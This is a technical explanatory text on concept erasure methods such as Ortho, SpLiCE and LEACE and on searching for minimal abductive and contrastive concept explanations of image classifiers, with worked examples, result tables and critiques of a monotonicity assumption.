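The penalty λ pushes most weights to zero. To erase a concept, one sets its weight to zero and adds up the remaining weighted concept vectors. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* rules out negative weights on the grounds that most concepts, such as "tiger", have no meaningful opposite.

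In the two-vector example, without the penalty, *z* = 0.25*c*₁ + 1.25*c*₂. Erasing *c*₁ leaves 1.25*c*₂ = (0.75, 1), which lowers the cosine with *c*₁ only from 0.71 to 0.60. SpLiCE removes the component that the decomposition assigns to *c*₁ but leaves the overlap between *c*₁ and *c*₂. This is sensible if *c*₁ is "water" and *c*₂ is "sea", since a picture of the sea contains water. But it doesn't meet the definition of erasure as zero strength, and the head may still respond to water.

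Concepts with negative strength often already have a weight of zero in SpLiCE, in which case erasing them changes nothing. SpLiCE is therefore poorly suited to finding explanations such as {bay (+), countryside (−)}, where part of the evidence is that the embedding points away from a concept.

The method assumes that CLIP's embedding of an image is a weighted sum of the embeddings of its concepts. "Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)" tests this by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and comparing its embedding with the best weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings. The average cosine similarity was about 0.76, so the assumption holds only roughly. Even with 15,000 concepts, embeddings rebuilt from the concepts were often no closer to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from random vectors, although they classified images much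 better. The paper suggests that CLIP also encodes details without a clear meaning, which the concepts cannot reproduce.

A fixed head may still depend on those details. Rebuilding VGG19's embeddings changed the predicted class so often, even without erasing a concept, that Canizales and colleagues stopped using SpLiCE with that network. SpLiCE works better with CLIP. Removing the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" from photographs of faces lowered CLIP's accuracy at detecting glasses from 0.88 to 0.69, while its accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

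### LEACE

LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", starts from pictures labelled as having or lacking the concept. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at detecting a concept exactly when pictures with and without it have the same average embedding. LEACE makes the two averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible on average. For a single concept, its formula simplifies to

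*r* = *z* − *m* · [*m*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*z* − μ)] / [*m*ᵀΣ⁻¹*m*],

where *m* is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The method moves each embedding along *m*, by an amount that takes account of how the embedding's numbers vary together.

Suppose two pictures with the sea have embeddings (1, 2) and (1, 0), and two without it have (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). The averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so *m* = (2, 2). Here the LEACE formula subtracts each embedding's first number from both of its numbers. Both groups end up at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they can't be told apart. Plain projection along *m* also makes the averages equal, but its mean squared change is 2.5, compared with 2 for LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) includes a proof that the two methods are the same if the embeddings have an average of zero and uncorrelated coordinates with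 equal variance.

LEACE equalises groups rather than individual images. The erased embedding (0, 1) still has a cosine of 0.71 with *m*, so its strength along the concept's direction is not zero. Of the three methods, only Ortho is designed to reduce this strength to zero for every image.

The guarantee also holds only for linear classifiers on the data used to fit the eraser. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LEACE on face photographs with CLIP and three other vision encoders. On the fitting data, a linear probe for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. On new faces, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55, but small non-linear networks reached 0.86 to 0.90, so most of the information remained. A linear head is less able to use this information because each class score is a weighted sum whose average no longer depends on the concept, though the scores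 of individual images can still vary with it.

How well LEACE erases a concept from new data also depends on the sample size. Canizales and colleagues fitted it on 500 samples. Work by He and colleagues shows that, for a strong concept and embeddings rescaled to equal variance, the squared difference between the averages that remains on new data scales with *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* the number of samples. With 512 dimensions and 500 samples, this ratio is about 1, so it would be wise to check the erasure on other images.

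### Preserving what the head needs

Making the averages equal determines which direction an eraser removes but not where the embeddings land. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, use this freedom to protect a chosen label *y*, such as the class. Their method requires

Cov(*r*, concept) = 0 and Cov(*r*, *y*) = Cov(*z*, *y*),

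and makes the smallest average change that satisfies both conditions. They named it SPLICE, but later papers call it SPLINCE, which avoids confusion with SpLiCE.

Suppose that three of the four pictures in the LEACE example show a boat and the one at (−1, −2) does not. The covariance between the embeddings and "boat" is then (0.25, 0.5). SPLINCE preserves it by leaving (1, 2) and (−1, −2) in place, moving (1, 0) to (−1, −2) and moving (−1, 0) to (1, 2). The average embeddings of the pictures with and without the sea are equal, as required, but the mean squared change is 4, twice that of LEACE.

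Both methods make the same pairs of pictures indistinguishable, so a newly trained classifier could do equally well after either. Holstege and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers trained without a penalty on their weights. But a fixed head receives different inputs from each method, so its predictions will typically differ. Concept explanations always use a fixed head, so the choice of eraser can change the explanations.

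In one test, Holstege and colleagues erased gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of Llama 2 7B, a language model, while trying to preserve factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". They measured how much a one-point rise in the score for stereotype or for factual gender multiplied the odds that the model would continue with "he" instead of "she".

| Eraser | Effect of stereotype | Effect of factual gender |
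|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

SPLINCE protected factual gender from the erasure, but it also raised the effect of factual gender well above its original level. Similarly, removing "smiling" from face photographs while protecting "glasses" darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and tended to lighten it for people without them. Preserving a covariance can therefore amplify a concept in individual images.

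This method can also produce misleading explanations. We might erase "sea" to test whether the "ship" prediction depends on it. If we choose "ship" as the label to protect, the method preserves the association we want to test, and the prediction may survive for that reason. Protecting other concepts, such as "boat" or "harbour", would be safer. Holstege and colleagues note that their formula can preserve any direction other than the one it removes.

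### How much of the concept goes away

Canizales and colleagues checked whether concepts erased in CLIP's space stayed erased after the embeddings were mapped back. They trained separate linear detectors on labelled pictures, with a target of 1 for pictures with the concept and 0 for the rest. For a group of pictures with wheels and no ears, the "wheels" score was 0.92. After they erased "wheels" and mapped the embeddings back, the score was still 0.79. Erasing "ears" instead lowered the "wheels" score to 0.84.

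Erasing "wheels" lowered the "wheels" score by 0.13, while erasing an unrelated concept lowered it by 0.07. Some of each drop probably comes from the translation to CLIP and back. The effect specific to erasing "wheels" is closer to 0.06, the difference between the two drops.

They repeated the test on three networks with horns and wings, the concepts that had revealed the losses from mapping:

| Network | Concept measured | Original score | Mapped there and back | After erasing this concept | After erasing the other |
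|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | horns | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| CLIP | wings | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.35 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 | horns | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| ResNet18 | wings | 0.11 | 0.18 | −0.27 | 0.14 |
| VGG19 | horns | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| VGG19 | wings | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

Erasing "horns" removed slightly more than a third of the score left after the mapping in all three networks. For VGG19, that was only 0.16, much less than the mapping had already removed. The "wings" score was already low in CLIP and ResNet18, and it fell by about 0.45 to well below zero. Canizales and colleagues describe the pictures as showing wings but not horns, while the scores suggest the opposite.

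The paper reports that all its checks passed, but the checks were lenient. One required only that erasing a concept lower its score by any amount. The others limited how much a score could change when the mapping was applied or another concept was erased. The reported limits go up to 65% for CLIP and 39% for ResNet18, and VGG19 needed much larger ones. A stricter test would set the limits in advance and compare each erased score with the score after mapping alone.

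The score of a "wheels" detector can stay high even if the erasure worked, because the detector may also have learned to recognise car bodies and roads, which the erasure should leave intact. The caption vector may also capture only part of what the network represents about wheels. In either case, "erased" means that the strength along one particular vector is zero, and other traces of the concept can remain.

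To map embeddings back from CLIP, Canizales and colleagues first tried inverting the map to CLIP mathematically instead of training a second map. With that inverse, erasing "wheels" raised the "wheels" score from 0.93 to 10.61, and erasing "ears" lowered the same score to −0.16. The inverse worked on unedited embeddings, but it evidently magnified the small irregularities that erasure introduces. A trained map avoided this problem, so they used one instead.

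### What a changed prediction proves

If erasing "sea" changes the prediction from "ship" to "truck", the model may have used the sea as evidence. The erasure may also have removed information that usually accompanies the sea, such as the shape of a hull, and this loss may have changed the prediction. Or the edited embedding may be unlike that of any real image, in which case the head's response to it reveals little about how the model treats real images.

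**Lost correlated information.** The second reading is a serious problem for LEACE, because a prediction can change even if the head ignores the concept. Suppose half of all pictures show the sea, and 90% of those show ships, compared with 10% of the rest. Suppose also that the head ignores the sea and gives a "ship" score of 1 to every picture with a ship and 0 to every other picture. The average score is then 0.9 for pictures with the sea and 0.1 for pictures without it. LEACE has to make these averages equal, so both become 0.5, and the score for pictures with the sea falls by 0.4 on average.

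He and colleagues proved a general version of this result and measured its effect on chest X-rays. They erased the concept of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. After erasure with LEACE, the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Collapsed lungs had been easier to identify when a tube was present, but after erasure they were harder to identify than those without one. The AUROC of a small non-linear network fell by only 0.021, so most of the diagnostic information was still present in a form that linear probes could not use.

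Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes the link between the embedding and the concept separately among images with and without the diagnosis. It erases what the embedding reveals about the tube beyond what the diagnosis implies. With this method, the probe's AUROC was 0.865, a drop of 0.042 instead of 0.176. Most of the original drop therefore came from removing information that the tube shares with the diagnosis. The remaining drop isn't a clean measure of reliance on the tube, because the method can remove two directions instead of one, and few images showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

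For the ship example, one could fit the eraser separately on ships and on other objects, given enough pictures of ships on land and of other things at sea. If the prediction changes under ordinary LEACE but not under the separately fitted eraser, the change more likely comes from losing correlated information. This test is not conclusive, because a model that uses the sea as a stand-in for "ship" relies on the association that the separately fitted eraser leaves in place.

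Ortho and SpLiCE do not force the averages together, but their concept vectors can also contain correlated information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) reports that probes gave weight to other features even when the training conditions strongly favoured learning only the concept. Caption vectors do not require training a probe, but CLIP learned from captioned pictures in which the sea and ships often occur together.

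Erasing a concept can do unnecessary damage to an embedding, and comparing erasers can show how much of an effect comes from the method. Belrose and colleagues removed parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", from every layer of several language models and measured the prediction error in bits per byte of text. For LLaMA 7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that also blocks linear classifiers but does not adjust for correlations within the embedding. Someone who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depended on parts of speech.

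The same team compared LEACE with INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes the direction the probe uses. To erase parts of speech from the language model BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the concept partly detectable, while LEACE removed 17. Erasure affected the model's predictions most at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, so the conclusion about where the model uses parts of speech depended on the erasure method.

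As a control, erasing random directions for LLaMA 7B left the error at 0.69, which suggests that the rise under LEACE was not just a response to any edit. However, this control matched the number of directions erased but not the size of the edit. As with the size test for a concept set, a fairer control for "sea" would move the ship's embedding as far as erasing "sea" does, but in random directions.

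It also helps to measure success and damage separately. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) defines completeness as how fully an edit removes the target property and selectivity as how well it preserves the others, both from 0 to 1. It combines them in their harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 scores 0.45. Making no edit scores zero because its completeness is zero. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful edits may remove the concept more completely but also cause more collateral damage, which makes it harder to attribute a changed output to the concept.

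**Unrealistic embeddings.** Realistic parts can combine into an embedding that no picture would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in which all real embeddings lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also tested three common ways of editing language models, and each moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

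Erasing a concept can produce an embedding that no real image would have. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the head's output, which is the case for most directions in a ten-class ResNet18. Grant and colleagues show that, in networks with more layers after the edit, unnatural activations can switch on pathways that real inputs leave inactive, and that these pathways may even produce the result the researcher expected. A linear head has no such pathways, but it still assigns a class to an impossible embedding.

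One check is to compare the ten class scores after erasure with those of real pictures. If the "ship" score is lower than for any real photograph, the change of class is weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary pictures without the sea. For ResNet18, one can also look for negative numbers in the embedding, since the network itself never produces them there. The map back from CLIP may introduce some even without erasure, so the erased embeddings should be compared with embeddings that only went through the maps.

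A milder edit may avoid the problem. After centring, zero strength is the level of the average picture, not of a picture without the concept. One can instead set Ortho's target *t* to the dot product typical of real pictures without the sea. If the class changes at that value too, and random edits of the same size rarely change it, the evidence that the classification depends on the concept is considerably stronger.

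If a prediction stays the same after a concept is erased, the model may still have used that concept. Another concept may have been sufficient by itself, which a search over sets of concepts can reveal. The erasure may also have been incomplete, which no search over the listed concepts can correct. For example, if erasing "wheels" leaves some of the concept in the embedding, a set such as {road} may appear sufficient for "car" only because the head can still detect the wheels.

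## Searching for the smallest sets

With 300 concepts, there are 2³⁰⁰ sets that might be explanations, and checking even one against the exact definition takes a lot of computation. Canizales and colleagues assume monotonicity to reduce that computation, and they explore only some of the sets. Monotonicity often fails in their measurements, which affects both abductive and contrastive explanations.

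### One run of the head instead of 2ⁿ

Confirming by brute force that a set *X* is abductive requires keeping *X* and trying every combination of keeping or erasing the other concepts. For a list of *n* concepts, this takes 2^(*n* − |*X*|) runs of the head, where |*X*| is the number of concepts in *X*. At a million runs per second, 40 free concepts would take 13 days and 60 would take more than 36,000 years. Contrastive sets take far fewer runs to check because only the concepts inside the set vary, so a set of eight takes at most 256 runs.

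Monotonicity removes the exponential cost. Formally, Canizales and colleagues assume that for every vector *b* of kept and erased concepts, and every concept *j*,

if head(erase(*z*, *b*)) = *k*, then head(erase(*z*, *b* with *b*ⱼ = 1)) = *k*.

Under this assumption, one run of the head settles each check:

- *X* is weakly abductive if the class stays the same when everything outside *X* is erased.
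- *X* is weakly contrastive if the class changes when all of *X* is erased and everything else is kept.

The proof for abductive sets starts from the case where only *X* is kept. Restoring concepts one at a time then produces every other case the definition covers. If the first case gives the original class, monotonicity guarantees that restoring concepts never changes it, so every case gives that class.

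The proof for contrastive sets runs in the other direction. Suppose erasing part of *X* changes the class. If also erasing the rest of *X* brought back the original class, then restoring the rest would turn the original class into another, which monotonicity forbids. So erasing all of *X* must also change the class.

A similar shortcut was used earlier for classifiers whose output never falls when an input rises, such as a credit score that never falls when income rises. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) gives algorithms that explain any such classifier in a number of steps polynomial in the number of features. Each check runs the classifier twice, with the free features at their lowest values and then at their highest. If both runs give the same class, every input in between does too. The concept version needs only one run because the other extreme, with every concept kept,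 is the original prediction.

The searches for concept explanations aim for subset-minimal sets. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023) point out in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* that finding such a set takes a number of checks proportional to the number of features, while finding the smallest set can take exponentially many.

### Three search algorithms

Canizales and colleagues use three algorithms, which they call NaiveEnum, XpEnum and XpSatEnum.

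**NaiveEnum** tests the empty set, then every single concept, then every pair, and so on up to a chosen size limit. The researchers used a limit of two, which gives 300 single concepts and 44,850 pairs for a list of 300 concepts. The limit rules out longer explanations, but they found that short ones usually apply to more images.

When a set passes the check, the algorithm is supposed to ignore every larger set that contains it. The printed pseudocode doesn't fully do this, because it only stops extending the sets that passed. In the car example without grass, {wheels} passes and {road} fails. The pseudocode would then add wheels to {road} and report {wheels, road} as a separate explanation. An implementation can avoid this by skipping every candidate that contains an explanation already found.

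**XpEnum** looks for both kinds of explanation at once, using the fact that each kind consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other. It adapts an algorithm that Ignatiev and colleagues published in 2020:

1. Find a minimal set *S* that shares a concept with every contrastive explanation found so far and doesn't contain any abductive explanation found so far. If there is no such set, stop.
2. Keep *S*, erase everything else and run the head.
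3. If the class stays the same, *S* is sufficient. Go through its concepts one at a time, removing each one that the class can do without, and record what is left as an abductive explanation.
4. If the class changes, the erased concepts are enough to change it. Go through them one at a time, restoring each one whose erasure is unnecessary, and record what is left as a contrastive explanation.
5. Return to step 1.

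For the car with wheels, road and windows, the search takes four rounds if it tries concepts in the order road, wheels, windows:

| Round | Concepts kept | Score | Explanation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | −3 | contrastive: {wheels, windows} |
| 2 | wheels | 1 | abductive: {wheels} |
| 3 | windows | −1 | contrastive: {wheels, road} |
| 4 | road, windows | 1 | abductive: {road, windows} |

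Any other set that includes a concept from each of the two contrastive explanations must contain one of the abductive explanations already found, so the list is complete and the search stops.

Each round finds only one explanation. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), which uses a similar loop for finite automata, notes that the number of abductive explanations can be exponential in the number of contrastive ones. For example, ten contrastive explanations of two concepts each, with no concept in common, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal hitting sets. Canizales and colleagues stop XpEnum after 250 rounds, so its lists may be incomplete.

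**XpSatEnum** searches for explanations that the 250 rounds missed. It pools the explanations that XpEnum found for a group of similar images, tests each one on every image in the group, and shrinks those that pass. For cars that ResNet18 labelled correctly, with Ortho as the eraser, this raised the average number of abductive explanations per image from about 43 to 548, and of contrastive ones from 8 to 1,602. XpSatEnum can only find combinations of concepts contained in an explanation in the pool, so it may still miss an explanation that XpEnum missed for every image.

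### Running times

The choice of eraser affects the running time as much as the choice of search does. Canizales and colleagues give these approximate times for groups of 700 images, with a limit of 10 hours per run:

| Search | Ortho | SpLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaiveEnum, up to two concepts | 1.5 to 2 hours | 1.5 to 2 hours | nearly 2 hours for 150 concepts, about 10 hours for 500 |
| XpEnum, 250 rounds | 5 to 10 minutes | 5 to 10 minutes | often more than 10 hours |
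| XpSatEnum | 5 hours on average | 2 hours on average | often impractical |

With Ortho or SpLiCE, XpEnum takes less than a second per image. Ortho can reuse most of its matrix calculations, and SpLiCE has to decompose each embedding only once. LEACE has to compute a new transformation for every set of concepts it erases. NaiveEnum tests the same sets on every image, so it can store and reuse these transformations. XpEnum tests different sets on different images, so it can rarely reuse them. XpSatEnum with LEACE could exceed the graphics card's 40 GB of memory.

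The early rounds of XpEnum keep very few concepts, so the class usually changes and the search finds contrastive explanations first. With LEACE, it typically found about ten contrastive explanations per image and ran out of time before finding any abductive ones. NaiveEnum with LEACE also found no abductive explanations in most groups, because keeping only two concepts was not enough to preserve the class. A missing abductive explanation in these results is due to the limits of the search and is not evidence about the model.

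### A concept that counts against the class

Suppose the car photograph also shows grass, which the model treats as evidence against "car". The model now predicts "car" whenever

4·wheels + 2·road + 2·windows − 2·grass − 3 > 0.

With all four concepts present, the score is 3, so the prediction is still "car". But monotonicity no longer holds. Keeping only the wheels gives a score of 1, and the model predicts "car". Restoring the grass then lowers the score to −1 and changes the prediction.

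The one-run check never looks at that second case. It erases everything except the wheels, including the grass, and accepts {wheels} as sufficient. It accepts {road, windows} for the same reason, although restoring the grass lowers that score from 1 to −1 as well. These are the results of applying the exact definitions:

| Kind of explanation | One-run check | Exact definition |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | {wheels}, {road, windows} | {wheels, road}, {wheels, windows} |
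| Contrastive | {wheels}, {road, windows} | {wheels}, {road, windows} |

Wheels and road together do suffice. Their score is 3 without the grass and 1 with it, and restoring the windows can only raise it. The one-run check therefore returns abductive explanations that are too small. This error matters because the photograph contains grass. The case in which {wheels} fails to suffice keeps two of the photograph's four concepts, so it is closer to the original than the case the check examined, which keeps only one.

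The contrastive row shows no error because the table assumes that the search tests every subset. In practice, the search takes a shortcut that can cause errors.

Something similar happens with pixels. Kelly and Chockler state that image classifiers are not monotonic, citing the photograph in which restoring a few pixels changed the label from "ladybug" to "eft". Concepts can cause the same problem, even though there are fewer of them and each covers more of the evidence. Any concept that favours a rival class can have the same effect as the grass, and a list of several hundred common words will usually include some.

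### How often the assumption holds

Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption on their own results. For each group of images, they took the 50 explanations that applied to the most images and chose five images for each. To test an abductive explanation, they restored ten randomly chosen concepts one at a time, checking after each whether the class was still the same. To test a contrastive one, they erased ten more concepts in the same way and checked whether the class was still different. All the tests used Ortho.

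| Network | Images | Abductive checks passed | Contrastive checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | deer | 87.8% | 88.8% |
| CLIP | horses and similar animals mistaken for cars | not tested | 92.3% |
| ResNet18 | cars | 72.2% | 87.2% |
| ResNet18 | trucks mistaken for something else | 65.5% | 93.9% |
| ResNet18 | satellite images of annual crops | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| ResNet18 | satellite images of rivers mistaken for annual crops | 52.5% | 90.0% |
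| VGG19 | cats | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| VGG19 | deer mistaken for cars | not tested | 83.4% |
| VGG19 | satellite images of annual crops | 98.9% | 78.6% |
| VGG19 | satellite images of lakes mistaken for pasture | 99.1% | 79.6% |

The abductive rates range from 52.5% to 99.1%. They are averages over individual checks, so they look like stronger evidence for the strict definition than they are. A single failed check refutes an abductive explanation for that image. If 52.5% of the checks passed, at most 52.5% of the tested pairs of explanation and image can have passed all ten. At least 47% of the pairs for the rivers therefore failed the strict definition, as did at least 28% for ResNet18's cars and 12% for CLIP's deer. The true failure rates could be much higher, since ten random concepts are a small sample of the hundreds on the list.

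Canizales and colleagues concede that strict sufficiency is not guaranteed and defend the explanations as probabilistic. They say the rates estimate how likely the predicted class is to stay the same when a few erased concepts are restored. They restored only a few because a uniformly random choice would keep about half of the list. The embedding would then be close to the original, where the class is likely to stay the same anyway, and this would inflate the rates.

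This is a reasonable way to read the VGG19 satellite results, but not all of the others. A set that preserves the class in barely more than half of the checks isn't sufficient in any useful sense. The test is also less demanding than it seems, because ten random concepts will usually include some that support the class and some that count against it, and these partly cancel out. The hardest case for an explanation is when every concept that counts against the class returns and every concept that supports it stays erased.

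The probabilistic reading also makes it harder to show that an explanation is minimal. In the grass example, suppose we keep the wheels and toss a coin for each of the other three concepts. The model predicts "car" in seven of the eight cases, or 87.5%. If we also keep the grass, it predicts "car" in only three of four cases, or 75%. With a threshold of 80%, {wheels} is sufficient but the larger set {wheels, grass} is not.

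*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that removing features one at a time does not always end in a minimal set if adding a feature can lower the probability. It also proves that finding a minimal probabilistic explanation of a single prediction is NP-hard for neural networks, even when the probabilities come from a fixed, finite dataset. Reinterpreting the explanations as probabilistic therefore weakens the claim that they are sufficient, and the claim that they are minimal still lacks support.

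A user can improve on the published averages by running the same test on each explanation separately. An explanation that held under all of several hundred random restorations deserves more trust than one that held under half of them, so when the two are shown together, each should include the rate at which it held.

### Whether contrastive explanations are safe

Canizales and colleagues say that violations of monotonicity do not affect the correctness of their contrastive explanations. They support this with a theorem that the one-run check and the original definition give exactly the same subset-minimal sets, even without assuming monotonicity.

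Suppose *X* meets the original definition because erasing only part of it changes the class. That part is a smaller set that changes the class when all of it is erased, so *X* is not minimal. In a minimal set, the class therefore changes only when every concept is erased, which is the case the one-run check tests. By the same argument, any smaller set that met the original definition would contain a set that passes the one-run check.

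The theorem supports the definition, but it does not guarantee that the procedure for shrinking sets finds a minimal one. A set is minimal only if none of its proper subsets changes the class. XpEnum goes through the concepts once, testing only whether each can be removed from the current set. This is enough under monotonicity, but otherwise it can miss a smaller set.

The grass example, which is not from their paper, shows the failure. The search starts with all four concepts erased, which gives a score of −3, and tries to restore them in the order road, wheels, windows, grass:

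| Concept tried | Concepts still erased | Score | Prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | wheels, windows, grass | −1 | not car | remove road from the set |
| wheels | windows, grass | 3 | car | leave wheels in |
| windows | wheels, grass | 1 | car | leave windows in |
| grass | wheels, windows | −3 | not car | remove grass from the set |

The result is {wheels, windows}, but erasing the wheels alone changes the prediction, since road, windows and grass together score −1. When the search tried restoring the windows, the grass was still erased, and without it the score stayed above zero. After restoring the grass, the search could have restored the windows too, but it didn't go back to them.

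A full run of XpEnum in this order does even worse, because all four explanations it returns are wrong. It returns {wheels} and {road, windows} as abductive explanations and {wheels, windows} and {wheels, road} as contrastive ones, just as it did before the grass was added. Each list still consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other, so checking one against the other does not reveal the errors.

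The published results suggest that some of the reported sets are not minimal. For the lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, the abductive explanation {fog, smoke, comet, duck} applied to 96% of the images and {fog, smoke} to 56%. At least half of the images must therefore have had both, but the larger set is not minimal for any image where the smaller one is sufficient. NaiveEnum was limited to two concepts, so the larger set must have come from one of the searches that shrink sets by deletion. This group of images also had the highest pass rate on the abductive checks, 99.1%, so a high pass rate when concepts are restored at random doesn't guarantee that the reported sets are minimal.

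The contrastive explanations also overlap, but less. For satellite images of annual crops, with ResNet18 and SpLiCE, {plate} applied to 96% of the images and {plate, field} to 6%. These add up to 102%, so a few images must have had both. Either a single pass of deletions or the gap in NaiveEnum's pseudocode could have caused this.

### Repairing the search

The simplest repair is to repeat the deletions until a whole pass removes nothing. In the example, a second pass removes the windows from the set, because the class still changes when they are not erased, and leaves {wheels}. Another option is to start with the concepts that count against the class. Starting with the grass would have produced {wheels} in the first pass.

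Repeated passes are enough when the prediction depends on one weighted sum, as it does here, but not always when there are several classes. For example, erasing three concepts together might change the prediction from "car" to "truck", and erasing only the first might change it to "ship", while erasing any two leaves it as "car". The search would then stop at three concepts because it could not drop any one of them, although erasing the first alone is enough.

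Testing every subset is the safest approach for short explanations. A contrastive set of eight concepts has 254 smaller non-empty subsets, and testing each one takes one run of the head. If none of them changes the class, then by the theorem the set is minimal under the original definition. A set of 20 concepts has about a million subsets, which is still feasible with a fast eraser.

This repair does not work for abductive explanations, where the cases to rule out involve the hundreds of concepts outside the set. But Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) show in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* that brute force is unnecessary when a prediction depends on a weighted sum, because setting every free feature to its worst value checks sufficiency exactly. To check {wheels}, we erase the road and windows and keep the grass. The score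 is 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, so the wheels are not sufficient. For {wheels, road}, the worst case is 4 + 2 − 2 − 3 = 1, so that set is sufficient.

The same method finds a smallest explanation without any search. With every concept at its worst value, the score is −2 − 3 = −5. Fixing the wheels at their actual value adds 4, fixing the road or the windows adds 2 each, and fixing the grass adds nothing because its actual value is already the worst. If we fix the concepts with the largest gains first, the wheels and the road bring the score to 1, which is above zero. {wheels, road} is therefore a smallest abductive explanation.

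This approach should also work for most of the explanations that Canizales and colleagues compute, although they use the one-run check instead. For each erased concept, Ortho subtracts a vector from the embedding, and that vector is the same whichever other concepts are erased. SpLiCE similarly leaves out a separate vector for each concept. If the map back from CLIP and the head are both linear, as in their experiments, each class score is a sum of separate contributions from the concepts, like the score in the car example.

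To use this, let *L*ᵣ be the predicted class's lead over a rival class *r* when all concepts are kept. Erase each concept *j* by itself and record *d*ᵣⱼ, the amount by which this reduces the lead. The value is negative for a concept that favours the rival. A set *X* is then weakly abductive exactly when, for every rival *r*,

*L*ᵣ − (sum of max(0, *d*ᵣⱼ) over all *j* outside *X*) > 0,

and weakly contrastive exactly when, for at least one rival *r*,

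*L*ᵣ − (sum of max(0, *d*ᵣⱼ) over all *j* in *X*) ≤ 0.

The grass example has one rival, "not car". The lead is 3, and the reductions are 4 for wheels, 2 each for road and windows, and −2 for grass. The set {wheels} fails the abductive condition, because 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, and passes the contrastive condition, because 3 − 4 = −1. Both results match the exact definitions.

For ResNet18, the preparation takes about 300 runs of the head per image, one for each concept. Each check then takes nine sums, one per rival class, and covers all the combinations that brute force would have to try. If *X* meets either condition, it still meets that condition after concepts are added, so trying to delete each concept once is enough to reach a minimal set. XpEnum can use these checks in place of the one-run check, and its duality argument then holds without assuming monotonicity. When a candidate fails the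 abductive condition, the program should take the set of all concepts outside it and shrink that set using the contrastive condition.

When CLIP is used as a classifier, the scores should be dot products with the class vectors instead of cosines. Cosines also divide by the length of the embedding, which makes the contributions depend on one another. That division scales every class's score equally, so leaving it out doesn't change which class scores highest.

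The sums are not valid for LEACE, which computes a new transformation for each set of erased concepts, or for a head with further non-linear layers. In those cases, the subset test still applies to contrastive sets, but a set that passes the one-run abductive check is only known to suffice when every other concept is erased. Restoring random combinations of the other concepts can expose some of the sets that fail when those concepts are present. It also helps to restore together all the concepts whose individual erasure raised the predicted class's lead, because that combination is more likely than a random one to overturn the explanation.

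## Explaining a behaviour across many images

A search can return hundreds of explanations for one photograph, which is too many to read, and they reveal little about other photographs. Someone who wants to know why a network mistakes trucks for other things needs to find the explanations that recur across images. Canizales and colleagues therefore group images into behaviours and count how often each explanation appears. They study two kinds of behaviour, correct and incorrect labelling of images from a single class.

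### Counting explanations

For every image in the behaviour, the search lists the explanations and marks each concept with the sign of its strength. The histogram then records

*h*(*X*, signs) = number of images for which *X* is an explanation with those signs.

Abductive and contrastive explanations have separate histograms. An explanation's coverage is its count in the histogram divided by the number of images. If {taxi (+)} has a coverage of 86%, it explains 86% of the images, and many of those images will have other explanations.

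Explanations that use the same concepts with different signs count as different explanations. Among the horses and similar animals that CLIP mistook for cars, one image had the explanation {road (+)} and another had {cart (+), road (−)}. Because of the centring, a minus means the image has less of the concept than the average image in the dataset.

Canizales and colleagues suggest that negative concepts can show which sense of a word the model uses. For ships, {bay (+), velvet (−)} was a frequent explanation. "Bay" is also a colour of horse, a meaning they argue the negative "velvet" rules out. For deer, they read {rack (+), industrial (−)} as antlers rather than shelving. But the ambiguity comes from the word, and so from CLIP's text vector. A classifier trained only on pictures doesn't use the word "bay", so the negative concept may just be correcting an imprecise vector.

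### The main experiment

The experiment covered five classifiers:

| Network | Earlier training | Images explained | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | captioned pictures | both datasets | 150 |
| ResNet18 | everyday pictures (ImageNet) | RIVAL10 | 300 |
| ResNet18 | satellite images | EuroSAT | 300 |
| VGG19 | everyday pictures (ImageNet) | RIVAL10 | 200 |
| VGG19 | everyday pictures (ImageNet) | EuroSAT | 200 |

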